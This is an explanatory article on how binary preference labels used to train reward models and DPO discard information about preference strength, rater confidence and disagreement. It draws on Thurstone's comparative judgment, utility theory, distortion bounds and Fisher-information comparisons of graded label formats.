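# What binary preference labels lose about the strength and uncertainty of human judgment

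## What does a binary preference label record?

A binary preference label records only which of two responses from an AI model a person chose. The people who make these choices, called raters, are mostly paid contractors. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels because there is no answer key for much of what they want from a language model, such as a clear explanation or a faithful summary. They usually use the labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model, the reward model, learns from the labels to give each response a numerical score, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well.

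### From two responses to a stored line

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games. A contractor watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and could pick one, mark them as equally good, or say they could not be compared. An average answer took three to five seconds. The researchers stored a pick as a weight of 1 on the preferred clip and a tie as a weight of ½ on each, and left out pairs the contractor could not compare.

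Work on language models also asked raters to compare outputs, but in varying formats. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), raters saw four continuations or summaries of a text, and the researchers recorded only the index of the one chosen as best. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) used pairs instead. Raters read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, then marked on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, raters ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. The researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, so four responses gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with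 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), raters chatted with the model. At each turn they saw two replies, picked the more helpful one and continued the conversation from there.

Consumer products now use similar layouts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, shows ChatGPT offering a user two answers side by side, and Arena, a public site for comparing models, with an extra button for a tie. Most of this variety disappears before training starts. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairs cut down to "chosen" and "rejected", so the training program receives a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

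### How the label trains a model

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, goes back to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and takes its name from Bradley and Terry's 1952 version. Let r(A) and r(B) be the scores of two responses, and let the reward difference Δ be r(A) − r(B). Then

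P(A chosen over B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

The further A's score lies above B's, the more likely a rater is to choose A, and the probability approaches 100% without reaching it. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores until responses written by their raters averaged 0. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

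Training then adjusts the reward model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For one label it is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss measures how badly the reward model predicted the rater's choice. It is about 0.05 if the chosen response led by three points, 0.69 if the scores were level, and 3.05 if the chosen response trailed by three points. Each training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, in proportion to the probability the reward model gave the opposite choice. The size of the push therefore depends on the reward model's current scores and not on how much the rater preferred the chosen response, which is not in the formula.

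The sizes of the scores matter in the reinforcement learning stage, where the language model trains to raise its score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. A gain of three points justifies more drift than a gain of a tenth of a point. The labels are ordinal, meaning they give only the order of the responses, but this stage treats the scores as cardinal, meaning the sizes of the differences between them can also be compared. Those sizes are calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula from how often raters choose one kind of response over another, and they may or may not match the strength of anyone's preference.

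Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the reinforcement learning problem just described, whose best solution has a known form: the probability of each response under the starting model, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here β sets the strength of the penalty for drift. Turning the equation round expresses the reward through the language model itself:

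r(response) = β log [ π(response) / π_ref(response) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt

π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref the probability under the starting model. The last term is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward difference. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss. In effect, DPO makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the starting model, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. The weight on each pair again comes from the model's own error. A DPO training set is the same list of prompts with chosen and rejected responses, so whatever a binary label leaves out of a reward model, it leaves out of DPO as well.

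### Four raters, one label

Suppose a user asks how an interest-rate swap works, and four raters compare two answers on a form with two buttons, A and B. Ana finds A far better because B's main point is hard to find in a page of jargon. Ben finds A slightly better organized. Chloe thinks the two are equally good, but the form has no button for that, so she clicks A. Dev has never heard of an interest-rate swap and can't tell which answer is correct, but he also clicks A.

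| Rater | Judgment | Label from the two-button form | Record under the 2017 rules of Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A is far better | A chosen | A chosen |
| Ben | A is slightly better | A chosen | A chosen |
| Chloe | Neither is better | A chosen | Half the weight on each |
| Dev | Cannot tell | A chosen | Left out |

The two-button form produces four identical labels, which record only the direction of preference. Chloe and Dev gave a direction only because the form required one. Ana and Ben differ in preference strength, meaning how much better they judge one response to be than the other. Chloe is indifferent and might well have clicked B if the answers had appeared in the opposite order.

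Dev lacks rater confidence, meaning he is unsure of his own judgment. This is easy to confuse with Chloe's indifference, but she has compared the answers and found no difference worth a vote. For all Dev knows, A is excellent and B is entirely wrong. Confidence also differs from strength of preference, since Ben may be completely certain that A is only a little better. Richer labels can blur these distinctions too. The 9-point scale used by Stiennon and colleagues measured confidence, so Ben and Ana could both have marked the top of it if they were sure. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses graded labels, which record a choice plus an ordered category of strength. Its middle category covers both "approximately equal" and "unsure", so Chloe and Dev would receive the same label.

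Rater disagreement is a property of a group: the spread of judgments among people who see the same pair. Here all four stored labels agree, although the judgments behind them range from "far better" to "no idea". A split vote is just as ambiguous, because two labels for A and two for B could come from four indifferent raters, or from two who strongly prefer A and two who strongly prefer B.

The difference between the two tallies affects the reward scores. If the reward difference Δ is fitted to this pair alone, with four votes for A and none for B, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite value is best. Under the 2017 rules the tally is 2½ to ½, which corresponds to a probability of 5/6 and a reward difference of about 1.6. A real reward model doesn't reach an infinite difference, because it fits many thousands of pairs with shared parameters and is often trained on each pair only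 once, but the four labels still push Δ upward. Christiano and colleagues also guarded against answers like Dev's by assuming a 10% chance that a rater responds at random, reasoning that people keep making mistakes however large the reward difference becomes.

### Why the field chose comparisons

Early researchers also tried having raters score each response on its own. Christiano and colleagues say they chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently, especially on the robot tasks. Ziegler and colleagues found that people rating text struggled to make fine distinctions consistently with absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores in experiments on synthetic tasks. *Optimizing with comparisons*, an Arbital essay on AI control, offers a possible explanation. A rating depends on what the system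 is capable of and what else it could have done, and a rater who sees only one option often has no sense of either. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for collecting more than order, but acknowledges that raters often do not know how to put a number on quality, even on a scale with a few fixed steps.

Christiano and colleagues also tested training on comparisons against training on exact scores. Both came from a program that knew the true reward, so the experiment did not measure human consistency. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because rewards there vary widely in scale and are hard to predict as raw numbers. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. Part of the early case for comparisons was therefore that they can be easier to fit, whoever supplies the judgments.

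Another reason, according to Lambert's course, is that judging two answers is far easier than writing a good one. This explains why developers collect judgments, but not what form those judgments should take.

The historical case is a good argument against scoring responses one at a time, but it does not show that a comparison should be binary. The Arbital essay describes a graded comparison, a signed number that grows with the gap between the two options. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) reports that researchers often turn rankings into a chosen and a rejected response, and leave the size of the difference out of the training target, because the result is easy to optimize. Lambert calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law" in his lecture.

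### Three places where information is lost

Information about how strongly a rater holds a preference, or how much they doubt it, can be lost in the rating form, the dataset or the loss function. The remedy depends on where this happens.

Ziegler and colleagues used a form that recorded only which of four options the rater thought was best. Recovering anything else the raters thought would require hiring raters and collecting the labels again. Disagreement between raters usually goes unrecorded too, because budgets are limited. Stiennon and colleagues sent most comparisons to a single rater so they could get through more of them, although raters agreed with one another only 72% of the time. Where they had enough overlapping answers, taking the most common of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

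Bai and colleagues collected preference strength, on what Lambert describes as an 8-point scale with no tie. They then discarded every comparison that a rater had marked with the weakest available preference, and treated the rest as binary and of equal weight. This filtering would probably have removed Chloe's answer, and perhaps Dev's and Ben's, while Ana's would have become an ordinary "A chosen". On helpfulness data, the reward model's score differences predicted raters' choices closely, in line with the Bradley-Terry formula, but the test pairs had been filtered the same way, so the result does not cover the pairs that raters found hardest to separate. Each line in the files that Anthropic released holds only one chosen text and one rejected text, so outside researchers cannot recover the strengths without the original answers.

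The summarization data lost less because Stiennon and colleagues recorded labelers' confidence, although their training loss used only which summary won. They used the confidence scores to pick out the more reliable labels when choosing between reward models, and they tried dropping low-confidence labels from training. Those labels helped the reward model less than the confident ones did, but removing them made it worse. The scores are still in the public files, where a sample record from OpenAI lists a choice of 1 and a confidence of 8, so anyone can train on them with a different loss.

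## What can binary choices reveal about strength?

A single binary label cannot show how strong a preference was, but many labels together can, because people are inconsistent. If people choose A over B 99 times out of 100, but C over D only 55 times, the preference for A over B is probably stronger. Psychologists based a theory of measurement on this idea long before reward models existed, and they soon found cases where it fails.

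### Noise as the unit of strength

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, set out a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He began with the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens on several occasions does not always pick the same one. He therefore supposed that the excellence a person sees in a specimen varies from look to look, following a bell curve around a most common value. That value is the specimen's place on the scale (S), and the standard deviation of the curve (σ) shows how ambiguous the specimen is. On each occasion the person picks whichever specimen looks better at that moment, and may not answer "equal". The distance between two specimens is then

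S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the share of choices that specimen 1 wins, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The square root is the noise in the comparison. It depends partly on r, the correlation between fluctuations in the two impressions. A generous mood, for example, raises both impressions at once, which increases r and makes the comparison less noisy.

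The simplest version of the law assumes that all specimens are equally ambiguous, sets r to zero and uses the common σ as the unit, so the distance is 1.414 times x₁₂. A specimen that wins 55% of the time is 0.18 units ahead, one that wins 76% is a full unit ahead, and one that wins 99% is 3.3 units ahead. The unit of distance is therefore the noise in people's judgment, and specimens that people confuse more often are closer together. The Bradley-Terry model works the same way but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one, and its reward points have no meaning beyond the choice rates they predict.

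So we can infer the strength of a preference from the errors. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, illustrate this with a person who picks one of four QR codes and earns a euro for each black square in it. The codes have 229, 232, 242 and 248 black squares. With unlimited time, the person counts the squares and always picks the code with 248, and would do so whether the next-best code had 247 squares or 20. With only a few seconds, the person checks a handful of squares in each code and sometimes picks the wrong one, more often when the counts are close. They prove that if choices follow the many-option version of the Bradley-Terry formula, the choice rates determine the value of every option, up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

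Thurstone's law originally described one person who judges each pair many times. He extended it to a group whose members judge each pair once, provided the group does not split into camps that favor or dislike certain features of the items. Preference datasets almost always rely on this extension, since developers rarely ask a rater to judge the same pair twice.

### A weak preference or a noisy prompt?

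The simplest version of the law assumes equal noise, which Thurstone thought was safe for lifted weights, since they look alike, but unlikely for English compositions. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone (1927) imagined three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, where B is one and a half times as ambiguous as A, and C one and a half times as ambiguous as B. He placed B above A by one standard deviation of A's noise, and C above B by one standard deviation of B's. Judges then prefer B to A and C to B at the same rate, 71%, although the gap between C and B is one and a half times as large. Equal gaps can also produce unequal choice rates. If B and C are equally good but C is much harder to judge, B might beat A 90 or 95% of the time while C beats A only 70 or 80% of the time.

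Responses from a language model have more in common with compositions than with weights. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the Bradley-Terry model with a separate noise scale q for each prompt:

P(A chosen over B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / q)

Multiplying both rewards and the noise scale q by ten does not change the probability that a rater chooses the better answer. Suppose that two answers to a spelling question differ by 1 point and q is 1, because anyone can check the spelling. Two answers to a tax question differ by 10 points, but q is also 10, because few raters know tax law. Raters choose the better answer 73% of the time for both questions. Standard training sets q = 1 for every pair, so it gives both pairs a reward difference of 1, and collecting more votes would not change that.

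To separate the two, a developer needs some quantity that is already in reward units. Khorasani and colleagues ask when a margin, an amount by which training asks the preferred response's score to exceed the other's, can play this role. They consider several comparisons of responses to one prompt, each with a known margin m, and suppose that the value of

t = (Δ − m) / q

is known for every comparison. Their Theorem 4.1 states that these values determine q and all the compared reward differences if and only if the margins cannot be written as differences between fixed numbers attached to the responses.

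An example with three responses illustrates the condition. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. The reward difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. If all three margins are 1, and t is 0.5 for A against B, 1 for B against C and 2 for A against C, then adding the first two values of t and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves −1/q = −0.5. The noise scale q is therefore 2, and the reward differences are 2, 3 and 5. If the margin between A and C is 2 instead, the margins are differences between scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. They then add up just as the rewards do, so the same calculation gives zero for any q. For example, t values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 exactly fit both a noise scale of 2 with reward differences of 2, 3 and 5, and a noise scale of 4 with reward differences of 3, 5 and 8.

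This result is about the model, and real labels fall well short of its conditions. A rater who clicks "A is significantly better" has not supplied a value of t, which would have to come from choice rates. Khorasani and colleagues checked two public datasets of graded labels from Nvidia. They found no prompt in the HelpSteer2 training data whose comparisons met the condition, and 12 among the 22,756 prompts of HelpSteer3, leaving aside one faulty record in each dataset that compares a response with itself. Nearly every prompt had only one pair of responses, and one comparison between two different responses is never enough. The researchers' training method has to estimate noise by pooling many prompts, and they do not claim that the estimate is the raters' true noise.

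### A typo and a dangerous mistake

Noise can also vary between pairs of responses to the same prompt. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements. One only fixes an obvious spelling error in an answer, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. Raters would choose the improved answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the improvements as equally important.

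Thurstone's full equation explains how a tiny improvement can win so reliably. Two answers that differ by one typo share everything else that could make a rater's impressions fluctuate, so the correlation r between those impressions is close to 1 and the noise in the comparison is close to zero. Even a very small gap between the answers is then many times larger than the noise. The simplified law and the standard Bradley-Terry model both leave out this correlation. Thurstone thought he could safely set r to zero for complex specimens like handwriting, but he did not have nearly identical specimens in mind.

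Choice rates near 100% would be a poor guide to strength even if the noise were equal. A reward difference of 5 produces about one wrong choice in 150, and a difference of 10 produces about one in 22,000. Telling them apart would take many votes, and a few careless clicks would hide the difference.

### The impossibility theorem

Preference strength matters to developers, even though the better answer wins in both cases, because training involves trade-offs. A language model has limited capacity and can't drift far from its starting point, so an update that improves one answer may make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with.

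In one example with three prompts, model A is better on one by 100 units because it avoids a critical medical error, and model B is better on the other two by 0.2 units each. Counting wins favors model B by two to one, while adding up the gains favors model A by 100 to 0.4.

Their theorem says that no training algorithm that receives only ordinal comparisons of responses can pick the most preferred model in every case, however many comparisons it gets. The proof needs only two models and two prompts:

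1. Let model 1 give the better response to prompt 1, and model 2 the better response to prompt 2. These are the only models available, and they respond identically to every other prompt.
2. Imagine two possible developers. They agree on which response is better for every prompt, but one cares more about prompt 1 and so prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about prompt 2 and prefers model 2.
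3. Since they agree about every pair of responses, both developers produce exactly the same dataset.
4. An algorithm that sees the same dataset must return the same model, and that model is the wrong one for one of the developers.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that binary labels can never reveal strength. Step 3 assumes that a developer with a slight preference and a developer with an overwhelming one give the same label every time, as in the QR code example with unlimited time. If choices are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known noise scale, the two developers' datasets will differ once there are enough labels. An improvement worth 0.2 units of noise is chosen 55% of the time, and one worth 100 units is chosen practically always. An algorithm can then recover the reward differences from repeated comparisons and add them up across prompts.

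Whitfill and Slocum anticipate this reply. They answer that choice rates can be misleading, as the typo shows, and that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which gives no rate. The second answer is weaker than it looks, because a reward model may be able to learn as much from one vote on each of a hundred similar pairs as from a hundred votes on one pair. It scores every response with the same function, which, as Fang and colleagues point out, lets it predict preferences for prompts and responses it has never seen. If raters accept wordier answers in 60 of those hundred pairs and reject factual errors in 95 of them, the reward model can learn that accuracy matters more. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that standard RLHF relies entirely on this kind of generalization to learn strength. How well it works depends on how accurately the reward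 model identifies similar pairs.

Binary labels cannot show how preference strength compares across prompts if the noise in raters' choices has a different unknown scale for each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum show that if a developer's preferences between models satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, they determine the rewards except for one overall unit and a separate zero point for each prompt. Raters' choice rates also leave the unit for each prompt undetermined, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. The labels therefore lack one number per prompt, the size of its unit relative to the others. Standard training fills this gap by assuming that the noise is equal across prompts.

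### Asking a different binary question

Binary choices can also provide the missing number, if people choose between different things. Most economists would have denied this for much of the twentieth century. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) describes the standard view, ordinalism, as the belief that preferences only rank options and that choices reveal only that ranking. In 1909, the economist Vilfredo Pareto considered whether a consumer could compare two changes, such as going from x to w and going from z to y, but thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. In 1935, the economist R. G. D. Allen argued that only introspection, or asking people about their experiences, could support them.

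*An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (Suppes and Winet, 1955) describes a binary choice that reveals which of two differences in value is larger. A housewife who owns none of six household appliances is given two of them, a toaster and a waxer. She must then trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. She will presumably make the first trade if the step from toaster to waffle iron is worth at least as much to her as the step from waxer to blender. The method assumes that owning one appliance does not make another more or less useful.

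Suppes and Winet proved that a complete and consistent ranking of differences fixes utility up to a linear transformation. Only the zero point and the unit are left to choose, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Their axioms require, among other things, an option halfway in value between any two others. If the step from A to B is worth the same as the step from B to C, B lies halfway between A and C, and repeated halving can make the scale as fine as needed. Six appliances can't satisfy the axioms exactly, but a larger set would come closer. Kaufmann and colleagues rely on the same principle when they train reward models on comparisons ranked by strength.

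A rater could answer a question of this type about model responses: "Would you rather correct the dose in this answer or the typo in that one?" The label would still be binary, but it would settle the example in the impossibility proof because it compares an improvement on one prompt with an improvement on another.

Choices between gambles can also reveal the strength of a preference. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's choices between lotteries satisfy certain axioms, the person acts as if maximizing the average of some utility function. We can set the utility of a clean, accurate answer to 1 and that of a dangerous one to 0. Suppose a person can choose between an accurate answer with a typo, for certain, and a lottery that usually gives the clean answer and occasionally the dangerous one. If the person is indifferent when the chance of the dangerous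 answer is 1 in 10,000, the typo lowers utility by one ten-thousandth as much as the dangerous mistake does. Ordinary comparisons could not have shown this difference, because people would nearly always prefer the corrected answer, whether the correction removed a typo or a dangerous mistake.

Economists have argued for decades about what these utilities measure. Baccelli and Mongin explain that the von Neumann-Morgenstern function is unique up to a linear transformation only if preferences must be represented by average utility. Squaring the averages (when they are positive) would represent the same choices just as well, so the theorem does not prove that the utilities measure how strongly anyone feels. This is a serious limitation for a psychologist but perhaps a smaller one for a developer, because reinforcement learning also maximizes an average. A language model that gives a good answer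 99 times and a dangerous one once is a lottery over responses, and Whitfill and Slocum use this fact in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to derive their rewards from preferences between whole models.

In practice, these questions are harder than choosing between two answers. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a rater might need weeks to decide which of two complete models is better. Choices between lotteries also depend on people's beliefs about probability, and Suppes and Winet turned to utility differences partly because those beliefs are hard to separate from utility in experiments. How much information about strength a binary label loses therefore depends on what the rater was comparing as well as on the label.

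### Trade-offs between people

The strength of preferences also matters when a model serves many people who want different things. Suppose 80% of users slightly prefer one answer and 20% strongly prefer another. A majority vote would choose the first answer, even though the second might do more good in total.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1, and chooses response x over y with the Bradley-Terry probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The parameter β is the same for everyone, and a higher β means less noise. The paper then calculates a training method's distortion, which is the highest average utility that any model could reach divided by the average utility that the method reaches, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that average utility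 could have been twice as high in the worst case.

If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This ratio is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. The proof uses a minority with a strong preference and a majority with a weak one. When β is 5, about 20% of users value response A at 1 and all other responses at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and all other responses at 0.1. A's average utility is about 0.20, and every other response's is about 0.08. Yet A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the formula flattens out for large differences in utility. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it shifts a user's probability of choosing A only about four times as far from 50%. The other responses also split evenly against each other, since every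 user is indifferent between them. Every pair therefore splits about evenly, and the votes don't distinguish A from the other responses. If there are many responses, a method that has to guess will almost always miss A.

The bound grows with β because more reliable choices contain less information about strength. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the result to groups of users and also points out that choices reveal nothing about strength when they follow utility without error.

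Some methods do worse than others with the same votes. Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which searches for a model that no alternative can beat on average in head-to-head votes.

| Method | Worst-case distortion with no limit on drift from the starting model | Worst-case distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | D(β), the best possible | D(β), the best possible |
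| RLHF and DPO | Above D(β), and at least about β when β is large; never above D(β)² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any bound for some ways of choosing pairs |

Part of the loss therefore comes from the training method. The exponential result for RLHF requires that most of the comparisons involve a response that the limit on drift prevents the model from using much. The reward model then fits these common comparisons well but misjudges the rare ones that matter. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the compared responses come from the starting model itself.

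All these figures describe worst cases, and distortion may be lower with real preferences. Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per person from real people's ratings of four coffees. On average, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.28 under NLHF and 1.08 under a method that could serve groups differently. They also prove that distortion within a group approaches 1 if nearly all of its members share a favorite that the model is allowed to give them.

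More comparisons from each user can help, but only if the method tracks who made them. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to RLHF and NLHF when each user provides several comparisons. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden types of rater, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, take up the case where the same user judges the same pair repeatedly, for the same task. If p is the probability that this user chooses A, the utility difference multiplied by β is

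log(p / (1 − p)) = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + …

With d votes from each user, we can estimate the first d terms without bias, and the remainder shrinks exponentially as d grows. One vote gives only the first term, which gives each minority member in the earlier example four times the weight of each majority member. The full series restores the true ratio of ten. Aiyer and Shao prove that ranking models correctly by average utility takes a number of votes per user proportional to log(1/gap), where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility between two models, and that no method can do better. Averaging standard estimates for each user can take a number proportional to 1/gap².

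That is encouraging, since logarithms grow slowly, but the result assumes that β is known and that each repeated vote is a fresh draw. A user who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it, which adds no information. Current data also contains far too few repeated votes. Arena's dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user across all pairs and tasks.

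A more basic objection is that strength may not be comparable between people at all. Suppose the 20% who valued response A at 1 instead value it at only 0.1, but judge so carefully that their choices have a tenth of the noise. Their choice probabilities would be exactly the same as before, so even a thousand repeats wouldn't reveal the difference. But A's average utility would fall to 0.02, a quarter of what the other responses offer, making it the worst response instead of the best. Thurstone's problem with handwriting specimens arises here with people. Gölz and colleagues avoid it by assuming that everyone has the same β and the same utility range from 0 to 1. Choices between lotteries don't help, because each person's utility scale still has its own arbitrary unit.

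Whitfill and Slocum avoid the question by taking a single developer's preferences as the goal, and they divide each rater's answers by that rater's standard deviation to put them on a common scale. This is reasonable if raters are all trying to follow the same guidelines and differ mainly in how they use numbers. If the raters are members of the public giving their own views, the division assumes that everyone cares equally overall, which is a decision about fairness that no measurement can check. Counting binary votes also involves a decision about fairness, because it gives someone who barely cares the same vote as someone who cares a great deal.

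## How much information does each kind of label carry?

Many binary labels together can show how strong or uncertain a preference is, which a single one can't, so the value of a graded label depends on how many binary labels it can replace. A label with five possible answers is only slightly more informative than a binary one when the two responses are about equal in quality, but it can replace six binary labels when one response is clearly better.

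### Why counting bits is not enough

Information is often measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A binary label can hold at most 1 bit and a seven-level label log₂(7) = 2.81 bits, but a label reaches these limits only if raters give every answer equally often. At a reward difference of 3, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters choose the higher-reward response 95% of the time. A binary label then holds only 0.28 bits, because the answer is nearly certain in advance.

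If Dev, who has never heard of an interest-rate swap, picks a button at random, each of his labels holds 1 bit but carries no information about the two answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models less extreme cases with an attention factor β, where a rater chooses A with probability σ(βΔ). This factor is the inverse of the noise scale q in the tax example, and it is small if the rater is hurried or the important difference is hard to spot. As β approaches zero, the labels become coin flips, however large Δ is.

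Capacity also doesn't show what a label is informative about. Xing analyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The true difference in the bars' closeness to the target (the gap) was known on every trial. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Each bar was equally likely to be the closer one, so people chose "left" about as often when the gap was large as when it was small. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the gap's size, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

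### Measuring what a label reveals about the reward difference

Fisher information is a better measure for this purpose. It describes how sensitive the answers are to the quantity a developer wants to estimate, here the reward difference Δ. If a slightly larger Δ would noticeably change how often raters give each answer, the labels pin Δ down well. If the answers would hardly change, the labels say little about Δ. For a label with several possible answers,

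Fisher information = the sum over all answers of (rate at which P changes with Δ)² / P

where P is the probability of an answer. With a large number n of independent labels, the standard error of the best estimate of Δ is about 1/√(n × information). Doubling the information is therefore worth as much as doubling the number of labels.

To compare label types, suppose that a rater's judgment of a pair equals Δ plus random noise from a standard logistic distribution, the bell-shaped curve that produces the Bradley-Terry formula. The label records only where the judgment fell relative to one or more thresholds. A binary label has one threshold, at 0. A label with a tie option has two, at −0.69 and +0.69 (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), so raters call a third of equally good pairs ties. A five-answer label adds thresholds at −3 and +3 to separate "slightly better" from "much better". Afsharrad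 and colleagues train reward models with the same formula but learn the thresholds from data.

The probability that the judgment is above a threshold t is σ(Δ − t), and it rises with Δ at the rate σ(Δ − t) × (1 − σ(Δ − t)). For a binary label at Δ = 0, the probability of "A" is 0.5 and rises at a rate of 0.25, while the probability of "B" falls at the same rate. Each answer contributes 0.25² / 0.5 = 0.125 to the information, for a total of 0.25.

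For a five-answer label at Δ = 3, the calculation has five parts:

| Answer | Probability | Rate of change with Δ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 0.500 | +0.250 | 0.125 |
| A slightly better | 0.409 | −0.168 | 0.069 |
| Tie | 0.066 | −0.059 | 0.052 |
| B slightly better | 0.022 | −0.021 | 0.021 |
| B much better | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

These add up to 0.269. The same steps give the information for the other labels. A developer who could see the judgment itself would get 0.333 at any Δ.

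| Label | Information at Δ = 0 | Information at Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.250 | 0.045 |
| Three answers | 0.296 | 0.083 |
| Five answers | 0.305 | 0.269 |
| The judgment itself | 0.333 | 0.333 |

When A and B are equally good, binary labels keep three quarters of the information in the judgment. At Δ = 3 they keep about a seventh, because raters choose A 95% of the time and would choose it only 98% of the time if Δ were 4. The same increase in Δ would raise the share of "much better" answers from 50% to 73%. With 100 labels for a pair at Δ = 3, the standard error of the estimate of Δ would be 0.47 for binary labels and 0.19 for five-answer labels. It would take about 600 binary labels to match the precision of the 100 five-answer labels.

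Most of that advantage comes from having a threshold near Δ. The single yes-or-no question "Is A better by at least 3?" would provide 0.25 at Δ = 3, nearly as much as all five answers. The five-answer scale also becomes less informative when Δ is large. At Δ = 6, almost every answer is "A much better", so the scale's information falls to 0.045, the same as a binary label's at Δ = 3. A binary label provides only 0.0025 at Δ = 6.

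Graded labels can also provide information about the size of the gap between two responses when nobody knows in advance which response is better. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3, in either direction. One binary label then carries no information about the gap's size, for the same reason as in the experiment with the bars. One five-answer label carries 0.17 bits, far less than the 1 bit needed to identify the size, so even graded labels have to be pooled.

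A developer who only wants to know which response is better has little need for a precise Δ when 95% of raters agree. Precision matters more for weighing one flaw against another, as with the typo and the dangerous medical advice, where nearly all raters agree about both pairs.

### More categories or better pairs

Statisticians have studied the same model in surveys, where people's answers depend on a hidden continuous judgment. Iannario, Monti and Scalera (2021), in *The number of response categories in ordered response models*, calculated how the number of answer categories affects the precision with which researchers can estimate a predictor's effect, such as that of a medical treatment. In their simplest model with logistic noise and evenly spaced thresholds, the variance of the estimate was 8.0 with three categories, 5.8 with five, 5.2 with seven and 4.9 with ten, so most of the reduction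 came from going from three categories to five.

Reducing ten categories to two multiplied the variance by 2.2 in this model. In a model with three predictors and a stronger main effect, the same reduction multiplied the variance by 5.9, probably in part because stronger effects push more answers toward the ends of the scale. Extra categories partly made up for a small sample. In the larger model, 100 people answering on an 11-point scale gave about the same accuracy as 200 on a three-point scale.

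One of their real datasets contains ratings of labor pain by 56 women on a line from 0 to 100. When the researchers divided the line into three categories, they detected no link between pain and the position of the baby's head. With five or eleven categories, the link was statistically significant. This is a single small sample, but it shows how coarse answers can hide an effect.

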